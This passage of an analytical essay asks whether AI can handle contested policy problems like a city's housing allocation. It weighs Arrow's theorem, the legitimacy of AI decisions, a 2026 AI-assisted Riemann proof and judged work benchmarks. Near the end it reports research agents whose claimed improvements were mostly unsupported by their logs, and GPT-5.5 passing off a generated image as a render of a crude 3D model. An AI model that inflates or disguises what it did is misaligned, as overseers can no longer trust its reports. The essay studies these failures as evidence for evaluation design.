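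This case shows that people can know much more about what will work without getting an answer much sooner, though one disease cannot show how common that is. Researchers could get results sooner by measuring bone density instead of waiting for fractures, but the effort to qualify bone density as a measure for trials took 12 years. Teslo attributes the delay to scattered data, weak funding incentives and a slow regulatory process rather than a lack of scientific ability.

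Getting people's consent can take even longer. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, observes that people have known for decades how to build better housing, yet housing is more expensive than ever, which she blames on a lack of political will. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that an AI would probably need to experiment on people or organisations to discover something new about economic policy, and that societies will not, and should not, let such experiments multiply quickly for AI's benefit.

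One reply is that the other eight years can also be shortened. Amodei expects human and practical obstacles to dominate at first, while intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors" over time. If the AI found empty offices to convert, the city would have less to build. If that cut the eight years to four, the programme would be 2.5 times as fast. Mukunda uses the Wright brothers, who tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, to show the value of feedback. Their example also shows that a clever person can sometimes make feedback faster. How far a city could do the same by testing its plans in simulations depends on how well the simulations predict what real people do.

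Amodei says, more specifically, that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work and researchers need huge samples to detect a small benefit. Housing trials also need larger samples to detect smaller effects. Suppose half the people who lose the city's lottery for flats are back on the street within two years. If a flat lowers that share to 45%, a trial needs about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If a flat lowers it to 30%, about 90 in each group are enough. With 400 flats and 900 applicants, the city could easily detect the larger effect but would probably miss the smaller one.

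But both trials take two years. A much better programme can be tested on fewer people, but the wait is shorter only if an earlier sign, such as missed rent, reliably predicts who will lose a flat. Amodei's reply therefore works better against the cost of trials than against delays like those in osteoporosis.

The AI Futures Project answers the point about experiments by comparing AI with people. It argues that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the world cannot be what slows learning. Future systems may need far less data, and ChatGPT can already learn about society from hundreds of millions of conversations a day. Those conversations might show what tenants worry about in the weeks before an eviction, but unlike a housing lottery, they would not show how much difference a flat makes.

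A bolder reply came from someone at an AI laboratory, who told Teslo over dinner that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive", so political will would no longer be an obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor predict only that AI will not master persuading people against their own interest. If a shelter would not harm the shop owner's trade, an AI might honestly convince him of that without contradicting their prediction. If the shelter would harm his trade, the council would have to compensate him, overrule him or rely on AI to persuade him against his own interest.

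### Conflicting values

Now suppose that every resident knows exactly what each policy would do and how long it would take. Three groups of equal size rank three policies for the city's money:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owners | Shelters | Rent subsidies | Treatment |
| Tenants | Rent subsidies | Treatment | Shelters |
| Nurses | Treatment | Shelters | Rent subsidies |

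Shop owners and nurses prefer shelters to rent subsidies. Shop owners and tenants prefer rent subsidies to treatment. Tenants and nurses prefer treatment to shelters, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whatever the council chooses, two-thirds of the residents would have preferred one of the other policies. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century.

If the council votes on two policies at a time, the order of the votes decides which policy wins. When it starts with shelters against subsidies, shelters win and then lose to treatment. When it starts with subsidies against treatment, subsidies win and then lose to shelters. An AI that knew every resident's ranking would find the same cycle, because missing information doesn't cause it.

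The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there are limits to what even a cleverer voting rule can do. His theorem covers every procedure that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a single overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out conditions that all sound reasonable, but except in the simplest cases, no procedure satisfies them all. The procedure must handle any coherent set of rankings. If everyone prefers shelters to treatment, the overall ranking must place shelters above treatment. No single resident's preferences may always prevail. The overall order of two policies must depend only on how people rank those two.

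A city that scores policies by points has to give up the last of Arrow's conditions. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, the policies in the table tie on three points each. If the tenants then move treatment from second place to last, shelters rise to four points and rent subsidies stay on three. Shelters now beat subsidies, although nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

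Arrow proved less than people often claim. His theorem does not show that every disagreement produces a cycle or that all policies are equally good, and it applies only to procedures that use rankings. An AI could interview thousands of residents about how strongly they feel, and a rule that used their answers might fall outside the theorem. Somebody would then have to decide how much lost trade equals a night in a tent, which is another value judgement. The theorem also applies to human councils, so it is not evidence that people handle such conflicts better than AI would.

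A mediator can also avoid the theorem by changing the rankings instead of the rule for combining them. Suppose talks with the tenants convince the nurses that their patients do better in flats than in shelters, so the nurses swap their second and third choices. Rent subsidies now beat shelters with the votes of tenants and nurses, and beat treatment with the votes of tenants and shop owners. This removes the cycle, although each group still has a different first choice.

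The economist Duncan Black described a general condition that rules out cycles in majority voting. It holds when the policies can be arranged in a line so that everyone likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no such line exists for rankings like those in the table. After the nurses change their minds, the policies can be arranged in such a line, from shelters through subsidies to treatment.

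The mediator could also find a new option. If all three groups ranked subsidised flats with a visiting nurse second, behind their own favourite, that option would beat each of the original policies by two groups to one. Rittel and Webber said that a wicked problem has no complete list of solutions, which helps here because there may be a better option to find.

An example with three policies and three groups understates the difficulty. Real plans differ in location, cost and rules at once, and when they do, usually no plan can beat every other by majority vote. A settlement then lasts only if residents agree to stop looking for a majority to overturn it. Experiments can show whether AI mediators secure that agreement more often than human mediators do.

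### The right to decide, and what a system leaves out

Levine says an outsider lacks the standing to decide such a question, but he still expects that AI could settle it. He compares AI to a social institution rather than a brain. A labour market turns an enormous number of human decisions into wages, and medicine turns them into advice. He also cites integrated assessment models, which combine thousands of research findings to estimate the costs and benefits of climate policies. People built these models, although nobody understands more than a tiny part of what goes into one.

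Courts and elections already produce answers to questions people disagree about, and Levine thinks AI will be able to as well. When he asked ChatGPT and Claude whether AI could resolve wicked problems, their answers implied that it should not, because it lacks standing. He attributes such answers to choices by the companies that make the models, and a company could choose differently.

He worries that people will accept it because the AI's answer will be instant and cheap, and their own will not be clearly better. They would lose the jobs that consist of making decisions, and also "the intrinsic value of being decision-makers". This loss would remain even if the AI's plan for the 400 flats were better than anything the residents could agree on.

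People do delegate decisions. A council lets engineers decide whether a bridge is safe, and few residents feel they have lost anything. If residents voted to follow an AI's housing plan for three years and could change their minds, they would still be making an important decision. Levine's objection is stronger when nobody votes and officials get used to accepting the AI's recommendations.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, also group AI with markets and bureaucracies, but they focus on what information each system discards and who gains or loses as a result. They use "coarse-graining", a term from the study of complex systems, to mean a simplified picture of something too detailed to handle whole. Examples include a census category and a language model, which compresses a vast body of text.

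Their clearest case is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. A few broad grades let buyers trade wheat without inspecting it, which helped every honest trader. But grain elevator owners could mix good wheat with worse until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, and they kept the profit. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the grades looked like a technical matter. Similarly, in the city, a model that summarizes caseworkers' notes might record that a woman refused a shelter bed three times but omit that her former husband sleeps there.

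Farrell and Shalizi conclude that replacing a bureaucracy with AI would not remove the politics. Public agencies have to satisfy several demands that can't be measured on a common scale, so no design is best, and an AI that relieves one problem will make others worse. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (Programmable Mutter, 2026), Farrell also asks to whom the government should respond. Some people want AI to make officials carry out their leader's orders more exactly, while others want officials to have more freedom to respond to the public. A housing department that obeyed the mayor perfectly would serve the mayor better but might not help anyone else.

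None of this proves that AI would do worse than the present system. A paper form with twelve boxes may leave out more of the woman's story than a language model that reads her whole file. Farrell and Shalizi argue more convincingly that AI may make it harder for people to complain. The woman could at least point to the box missing from a form, but what an AI leaves out may be very hard to describe in ordinary words, so the people it harms may know that something is wrong without being able to say what.

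Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what organisations know is not written down, such as which landlord will quietly accept a tenant with a criminal record. They also expect privacy concerns to keep some data from AI companies. The AI Futures Project treats social knowledge as a skill like any other. Some people acquire it by reading and talking to others, and a system that learns efficiently could do the same. A new caseworker learns about the landlord by asking colleagues. An AI could ask them too, but what it learned would depend partly on their willingness to tell it.

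### Which standards are at stake

The argument from irreducible error is about foresight. If AI clearly beats the best human teams over enough questions, those teams had not reached the limit of foresight. A tie would be harder to interpret, since both might have reached the limit or the AI might not be good enough yet. The prediction about persuasion is only indirectly relevant to agreement, because people would seldom endorse a method that involved persuading them to give up their own interests.

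Bottlenecks affect outcomes, especially their timing. Researchers could time each stage of similar housing programmes with and without AI to see whether AI shortens any stage besides the analysis. Until somebody does this, the claim that AI will redesign the other eight years is a forecast.

Conflicting values limit agreement. Arrow's theorem is proved mathematically, but researchers can test the reply to it by recording how residents rank the policies before and after talks, and by comparing an AI mediator with a human one. To study legitimacy, they can tell some residents that an AI wrote a plan and others that the council did, and see which group accepts it more readily. That would measure acceptance rather than a right to decide, and no experiment can determine how much making their own decisions is worth to people.

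Judged quality is the one standard that these arguments barely affect, because a sceptic can accept all of them and still expect experts to prefer the AI's plan.

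## Tests with a correct answer

AI has its strongest record on tame problems. During 2026, AI systems helped to settle several questions that had defeated mathematicians for decades. How much that should encourage a city council with 400 flats and 900 applicants depends on what the AI did and how closely the task resembled the council's.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 become rarer as numbers get larger, and Carl Friedrich Gauss found a way to estimate how many there are up to any point. His method gives about 78,627 primes below one million, and the actual number is 78,498 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, implies that the error in such estimates always stays about as small as it could be. Formally, the hypothesis is that the zeta function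 equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with a real part of exactly 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and a generalised version for a family of related functions. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. He didn't release a readable proof. His explanation, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, was that a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. That figure may not be reliable, because he later apologised for a joke about it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

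### What the proof checkers established

Mathematicians often need months to check a proof of this importance. With Lean they needed about a day, because nobody has to follow the argument. The kernel, a small part of the software, checks each step against fixed logical rules and rejects any that breaks them.

The communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their first concern was whether the code proved the right theorem. An author could prove something trivial under a famous name by changing a definition, such as making "zeta function" mean something simpler. Alpöge used the statement already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement 16 months earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it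 to suit his proof. Two separate programs confirmed that his theorem matched the Mathlib statement.

Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors, and several independently written kernels accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one kernel took 28 minutes. A bug in one kernel might let a false step through, but kernels written by other programmers in other languages are unlikely to share it. Anthropic had just gone public and had an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders ran these checks.

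Some slower checks were still running that weekend. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. By the next day, six kernels had accepted it in a check by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). There is now very little doubt that the proof is correct.

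A successful check does not show that an accompanying paper is right. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with that result did not match the written one. A check also does not explain why a theorem is true. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems, but the draft still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

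### Who did the work

Alpöge chose the approach, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov's method used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so the new proof replaced it with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Hindustan Times attributes the chain to Alpöge and its length to Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reads the same note as crediting Claude with the chain as well. On either reading, Claude supplied a crucial step. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that his summary of its parts of the argument "might make zero sense".

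He has not revealed his prompts or how much computing power he used, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, so outsiders can't fully separate his work from Claude's. An outstanding number theorist using Claude did something that people without AI had failed to do for 167 years, but the case doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. The European Mathematical Society (2026) made a similar point about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which came from mathematicians and AI models working together and followed a strategy close to one that three other mathematicians had suggested.

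The hundreds of further results that OpenAI released in October are better evidence about AI working alone. Most came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises, whereas Alpöge had guided Claude for months. But in mid-November many still had not been through the full set of Lean checks.

People working without AI may also have been close. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it on the same day as Alpöge's announcement, a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo called the paper incomplete. If he can repair it, the result will look like one that people could have reached without AI, but that AI helped them reach sooner.

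The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether to pay. Under its rules, it considers a prize only when mathematicians generally accept the solution and at least two years have passed since a qualifying outlet published it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. No such publication exists yet, so the institute can't award the prize before December 2028 unless it changes the rules. In its latest statement, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute calls the announcement historic but looks ahead to a "required state of rigorous human understanding". Within days, mathematicians settled whether the proof was correct. But a kernel can't check whether a proof that nobody fully understands deserves the prize, or who should receive it, because these are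 partly questions of value.

### Scores on three other tests

FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer tell the best systems apart. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch updated the benchmark in June 2026. That update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so even tests with a correct answer rely on people to check the answers carefully.

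ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so players must work out both the goal and the moves. People can solve all of them, but when the test launched in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. By September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had two results for OpenAI's model Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare companies.

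METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, it was at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that its tasks can't give reliable figures above 16 hours. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work without mistakes. A model that fails half the time would need close supervision in a housing department.

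### Which wicked properties these tasks have

All these tests lack the properties that come from conflicting values. The Riemann hypothesis has had a definitive formulation since 1859. Its proof is true or false, and the work stops when the kernel accepts the last step. Mathematicians may have had rival explanations of why the problem was hard, but these did not change what would count as a solution.

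ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to a wicked problem because the player doesn't know the goal at the start. But every game has a goal, and the program running the game registers when the player reaches it. The council could not discover its goal by exploring, because the shop owner and the man in the tent want different things.

The two properties that concern responsibility are also missing. Claude could try any number of bad arguments without harming anyone, and nobody lost a home because of the problems in Masullo's draft.

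The properties that concern knowledge apply only in part. A proof has an immediate and final test, and the Riemann hypothesis is not a symptom of a deeper problem that could bring it back once solved. However, Alpöge and Claude had no practical list of solutions to choose from, and earlier successes such as Stepanov's did not transfer directly to their case. The council faces both difficulties, so the proof is some evidence that AI could help it find an option nobody has thought of, such as a new way of combining flats with nursing care. The council would still have no quick or final test of that option.

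### Training with verifiable rewards

The missing properties also help to explain why AI has improved so quickly at these tasks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely in future. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0, so the average is 0.25. A common method compares every attempt with this average:

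advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group

The passes have an advantage of +0.75 and the failures −0.25, so training strengthens the steps that led to passes and weakens those that led to failures. Many versions also adjust for how widely the rewards vary. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that the model can sometimes solve.

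The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training with rewards based on simple automatic checks, and no worked solutions from people, raised a model's score on an American mathematics competition from about 16% to more than 70%.

This works well when the check is quick, cheap and hard to cheat. Lean can check proofs this way, and software developers can run tests on a program. The council can't try 16 housing plans on the same city and reward the four that work, and its January street count is easy to cheat. If human judges or another AI model scored the plans instead, training would make the model better at writing plans that score well, but those plans may not house the most people.

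### Whether the ability carries over

A model trained on checkable tasks might still become better at other things. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) tested more than 20 openly available models trained to reason. Most that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other fields. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. When trained by reinforcement learning, it also improved in other fields, but when trained to imitate worked solutions, it often lost some general ability.

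So training on checkable answers does not have to produce a narrow specialist. But the models in this study were much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The tests in other fields also had scoring rules, so the study is evidence only of transfer from one kind of tame problem to another.

Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation between models on a set of standard benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), written for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham also found one dominant factor, and a smaller one that separated skill at long tasks with tools from skill at mathematics.

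This pattern would appear whether or not mathematical training improved everything else. A company with more money can buy better training data for mathematics and, separately, for law, which will raise its model's scores in both. In any case, finding a common factor among tests with answer keys doesn't establish whether the same factor helps a model bring shop owners and tenants to an agreement.

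Work on the Riemann proof allows a small comparison between a task with a check and one without. Shortening the code is checkable because the kernel rejects any version that breaks the argument, and Sernau's team and Claude made it far shorter within five days. Explaining the proof to people has no such check. When Alpöge asked Claude to write it up, he got what he called an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'", and Rubinstein's guide is still unfinished. This is only weak evidence that AI's ability depends on having a check, because different people did these jobs and explaining such a proof may be harder than shortening it.

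In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Kit Yates (2026) interprets the proof broadly. He thinks people will remember it as the moment when AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". On this view, if AI can do the most difficult thinking, it should also be able to do easier thinking. Wang drew a similar conclusion from the proof. The newsletter Understanding AI considers this possible, but also describes a world in which AI models solve the hardest mathematics problems and "struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast".

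The broad interpretation assumes that what is hard for people is hard for AI. In March 2026, the best models failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3 games that people could solve, which is evidence against this assumption. Most of the gap had closed six months later, which is evidence that a present weakness may not last. But the games had a built-in test of success, which the council's problem lacks.

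Still, the proof leaves much less reason to doubt that AI can contribute an original idea to a long and difficult argument. The reader described earlier gave a 30% chance to the claim that cities following an AI's plan would reduce homelessness more than cities whose planners use AI. If they think the proof was one and a half times as likely if that claim is true as if it is false, they should raise their estimate to about 39%. A hundred more theorems would raise it much less than the first did, because they would mostly be evidence of the same mathematical ability.

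## Open-ended tasks marked by judges

Somebody has to read a city's housing plan to decide whether it is any good, and two competent readers may disagree. No program can check the plan the way Lean checked the Riemann proof. Many smaller, ordinary tasks also need a judge, because there are many acceptable ways to write a sales report or draw a floor plan. Several recent benchmarks give AI systems such tasks and have people, or other AI systems, mark the results. These benchmarks test judged quality directly, and their tasks are closer to the work of the city's staff than proving theorems is.

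### Professional work compared blind

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created its 1,320 tasks from their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a report or a set of slides. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports and some images into a report on an insurance claim (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI). The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

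Each model's work is compared with that of one expert who did the same task. Another expert from the occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks the products without knowing who made them. This takes more than an hour on average. In the first results, on 220 of the tasks, judges rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's products as good as the human expert's or better, the highest share among the seven models tested. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

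This is good evidence that AI can produce many professional documents that experienced judges like at least as much as an expert's. But GDPval leaves out much of what makes the city staff's work difficult. Its requests supply the full context, and it excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal data or conversations with other people. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI removed context from the requests, cutting them to 42% of their length on average, so that the model had to work out where to find the data and how to approach the problem. Even this test started from complete requests, which the city staff don't have when the shop owner and the nurse disagree about what the problem is.

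GDPval also has no results for experts who do the tasks with AI, which is the comparison that would matter most to the council. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated only how much time such experts might save. A task takes an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing an AI's attempt takes 109. Suppose the expert asks GPT-5 once, waits about 4.5 minutes, and does the whole job alone if the result is not good enough, which would happen 61% of the time:

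average time = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The expert would be about 1.12 times as fast. With the older model GPT-4o, reviewing would take more time than the model saved. The calculation assumes that the expert can recognise a good result by reading it, which is easier with an insurance report than with a plan whose effects take years to appear.

Skill at tame problems does not guarantee high marks on this kind of work. GPT-6 Astra saturated the hardest part of FrontierMath, but Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own version of GDPval, rated it about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. With that gap, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra may have stopped too early, since it took only 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol. In the edition of the company's test that Brand and Burnham reviewed, an AI model compared AI products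 with each other, so the ratings don't measure either model against a human expert.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses larger jobs. Its 240 projects include modelling and animating a set of earbuds and designing the interior of an apartment. Freelancers had already done most of them for clients. The projects took people 29 hours on average. Alexandr Wang, a senior author who worked at Scale AI at the time, later predicted that AI would outdo the best people in nearly every field.

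*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three people decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, published in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were crude. Some agents delivered corrupt files, and one video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

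The best score had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in the ranking of 10 November, nearly twice the score of any other model, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Some of this rise came from better testing conditions rather than better models. Brand and Burnham found that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. A fair test of AI should provide such help, but the scores don't show how much of the gain came from it.

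This test also has no clients to answer questions, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve working with a client or a team. They warn that an AI with a perfect score could still do worse than people at such work. Most of the city staff's job is talking to landlords, residents and other departments.

The results also make it risky to extend METR's time horizon to this kind of work. In software, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI, but on the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate does not fall as projects get longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music. So a system that can do a 16-hour programming task may not be able to do a housing study that takes a planner 16 hours.

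### Marking against a rubric

Paying experts to compare whole pieces of work is expensive, so many tests use a rubric, a list of points that a marker uses to score an answer. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one, the agent must work out which employees of a food manufacturer are readiest for a digital training programme. It has to find the relevant files among many irrelevant ones, and an AI model then checks its answer against facts listed in the rubric. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 30%. That score doesn't compare the model with consultants or lawyers, who might miss some of the same points.

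Later scores on such tests depend heavily on how strict the marking is. GDP.pdf tests reasoning about professional documents, and Artificial Analysis scores it by how often a model meets every criterion, so a model that met most of the criteria every time could still score zero. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 31%.

A rubric works well when a good answer consists of separate facts, but less well when the task is ill-defined. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) uses that term for tasks whose goals, limits or standards are vague or subjective. Zhou and Shbita examined IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model follows instructions about things like length and keywords. A program that always produced "AAA", whatever the instructions, scored 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. They also cite a finding that rewording or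 reordering the instructions can lower IFEval scores by up to 61.8%.

A total score can hide what changed. Zhou and Shbita had models turn written descriptions into diagrams and scored the results on syntax, logic, completeness and error handling. Better prompts raised one model's logic score from about 68 to 81, but its overall score fell. A council that saw only the total would reject the new version, even if it cared far more about logic than about the other criteria.

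Mazeika and colleagues tried using a detailed rubric for each freelance project but dropped it because work could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They asked instead for each project to be judged as a whole.

More seriously, whoever writes a rubric for a wicked problem decides what the problem is before anyone answers. Suppose a housing economist writes a ten-point rubric for the city's plans, with seven points for the number and cost of new homes and three for medical care. A plan to build flats might score 8 and a plan for treatment 4. If the nurse writes the rubric and reverses the weights, the treatment plan could win even though neither plan has changed. Judges who compare whole plans also have their own ideas of the problem, but when they disagree, the council can at least see it in the votes. A rubric hides that disagreement because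 its weights are fixed before the marking starts.

### Work that its users rejected

In software, researchers can measure how much automatic marking misses, because the same code can be tested automatically and reviewed by people. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. About 38% of its attempts passed the tests, but reviewers found none ready to use as it stood, because of gaps in documentation, testing or general quality. In a larger follow-up in 2026, project maintainers told METR they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. Passing the tests clearly didn't guarantee that code was useful to the people in charge of it, though the gap may have narrowed, because these agents are older than the best models of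 late 2026.

Research is a harder case, since part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. People who have worked on a question for months may be hard to please, but they are also the most likely to notice when a competent experiment doesn't address it.

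An impressive report can contain claims that the work behind it doesn't support. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) marked research agents on how they handle evidence, without an answer key. An AI model extracts each claim with an exact quotation from the agent's log, a program confirms that the quotation is there, and the claim earns credit only if an experiment the agent actually ran supports it. They applied this method to 119 runs in which agents tried to improve language models, design chips or break a record for training speed. Only 16–29% of the improvements that agents claimed were real when compared with the logged results.

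A judge who read only the agents' summaries would have missed most of this. If an AI system told the council that it had modelled its housing plan and expected a 20% fall in the street count, the panel would need to see the calculations as well as the plan.

### Polish, length and AI judges

In the first GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Claude won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, and GPT-5 about 39%. GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting errors, and a prompt that made it check its work, especially the layout, raised its win rate by five percentage points. The judges may have been right to reward formatting, since clients can reasonably want readable slides, but better formatting would not increase the number of people a housing plan houses.

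Judges can sometimes tell who wrote a piece of work even when the names are hidden. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models used many long dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person, and that Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. An expert who likes or dislikes AI could have let these clues influence their judgment. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about what the benchmarks do to make judges think like paying customers and look beyond superficial qualities.

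Length can mislead AI judges too. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) showed that a model could win many more comparisons just by giving longer answers, and they developed a statistical correction. AI judges may also prefer text like their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported such a preference, and Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* that these judges may be rewarding their own writing habits.

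The Remote Labor Index provides a direct test of an AI judge. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its overall pass rate matched that of human markers on four earlier models. It then marked two newer models:

| Model | Passed by human markers | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

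The AI judge ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, so it may be useful for tracking progress, but it was unreliable at judging how good the work was. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to produce a picture of a redesigned bathroom from its 3D model. The 3D model was crude, and GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. Catching the substitution required opening the 3D file in the right program, which AI judges often can't do, for the same reason that AI workers can't.

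Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses GDPval tasks, judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed exactly on 72–77% of comparisons. Human experts agreed 71% of the time in the original GDPval study. The two studies did not use the same comparisons, and agreement between AI judges could come from shared taste as easily as from accuracy.

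### How much a win rate can show

Suppose there is always a truly better plan, and each of two judges independently picks it with probability q. They agree if both are right or both are wrong. If they agree 70% of the time, close to the rate in GDPval:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.7, so q ≈ 0.82

Each judge is therefore wrong about 18% of the time, so an AI system would win about 82% of comparisons if its plans were always better and 18% if they were always worse. Because judges' mistakes pull every score towards 50%, if managers preferred the AI's plan in 30 of 40 cities (75%), the best estimate would be that its plan was better in about 90% of them. Taking the majority vote of three independent judges would reduce the error rate to about 9%.

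Real judges don't fit this model exactly. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its GDPval comparisons, below the supposed minimum of 18%, probably because judges make fewer mistakes when one product is obviously worse. For the same reason, an AI system with a large enough lead could win more than 82% of the time.

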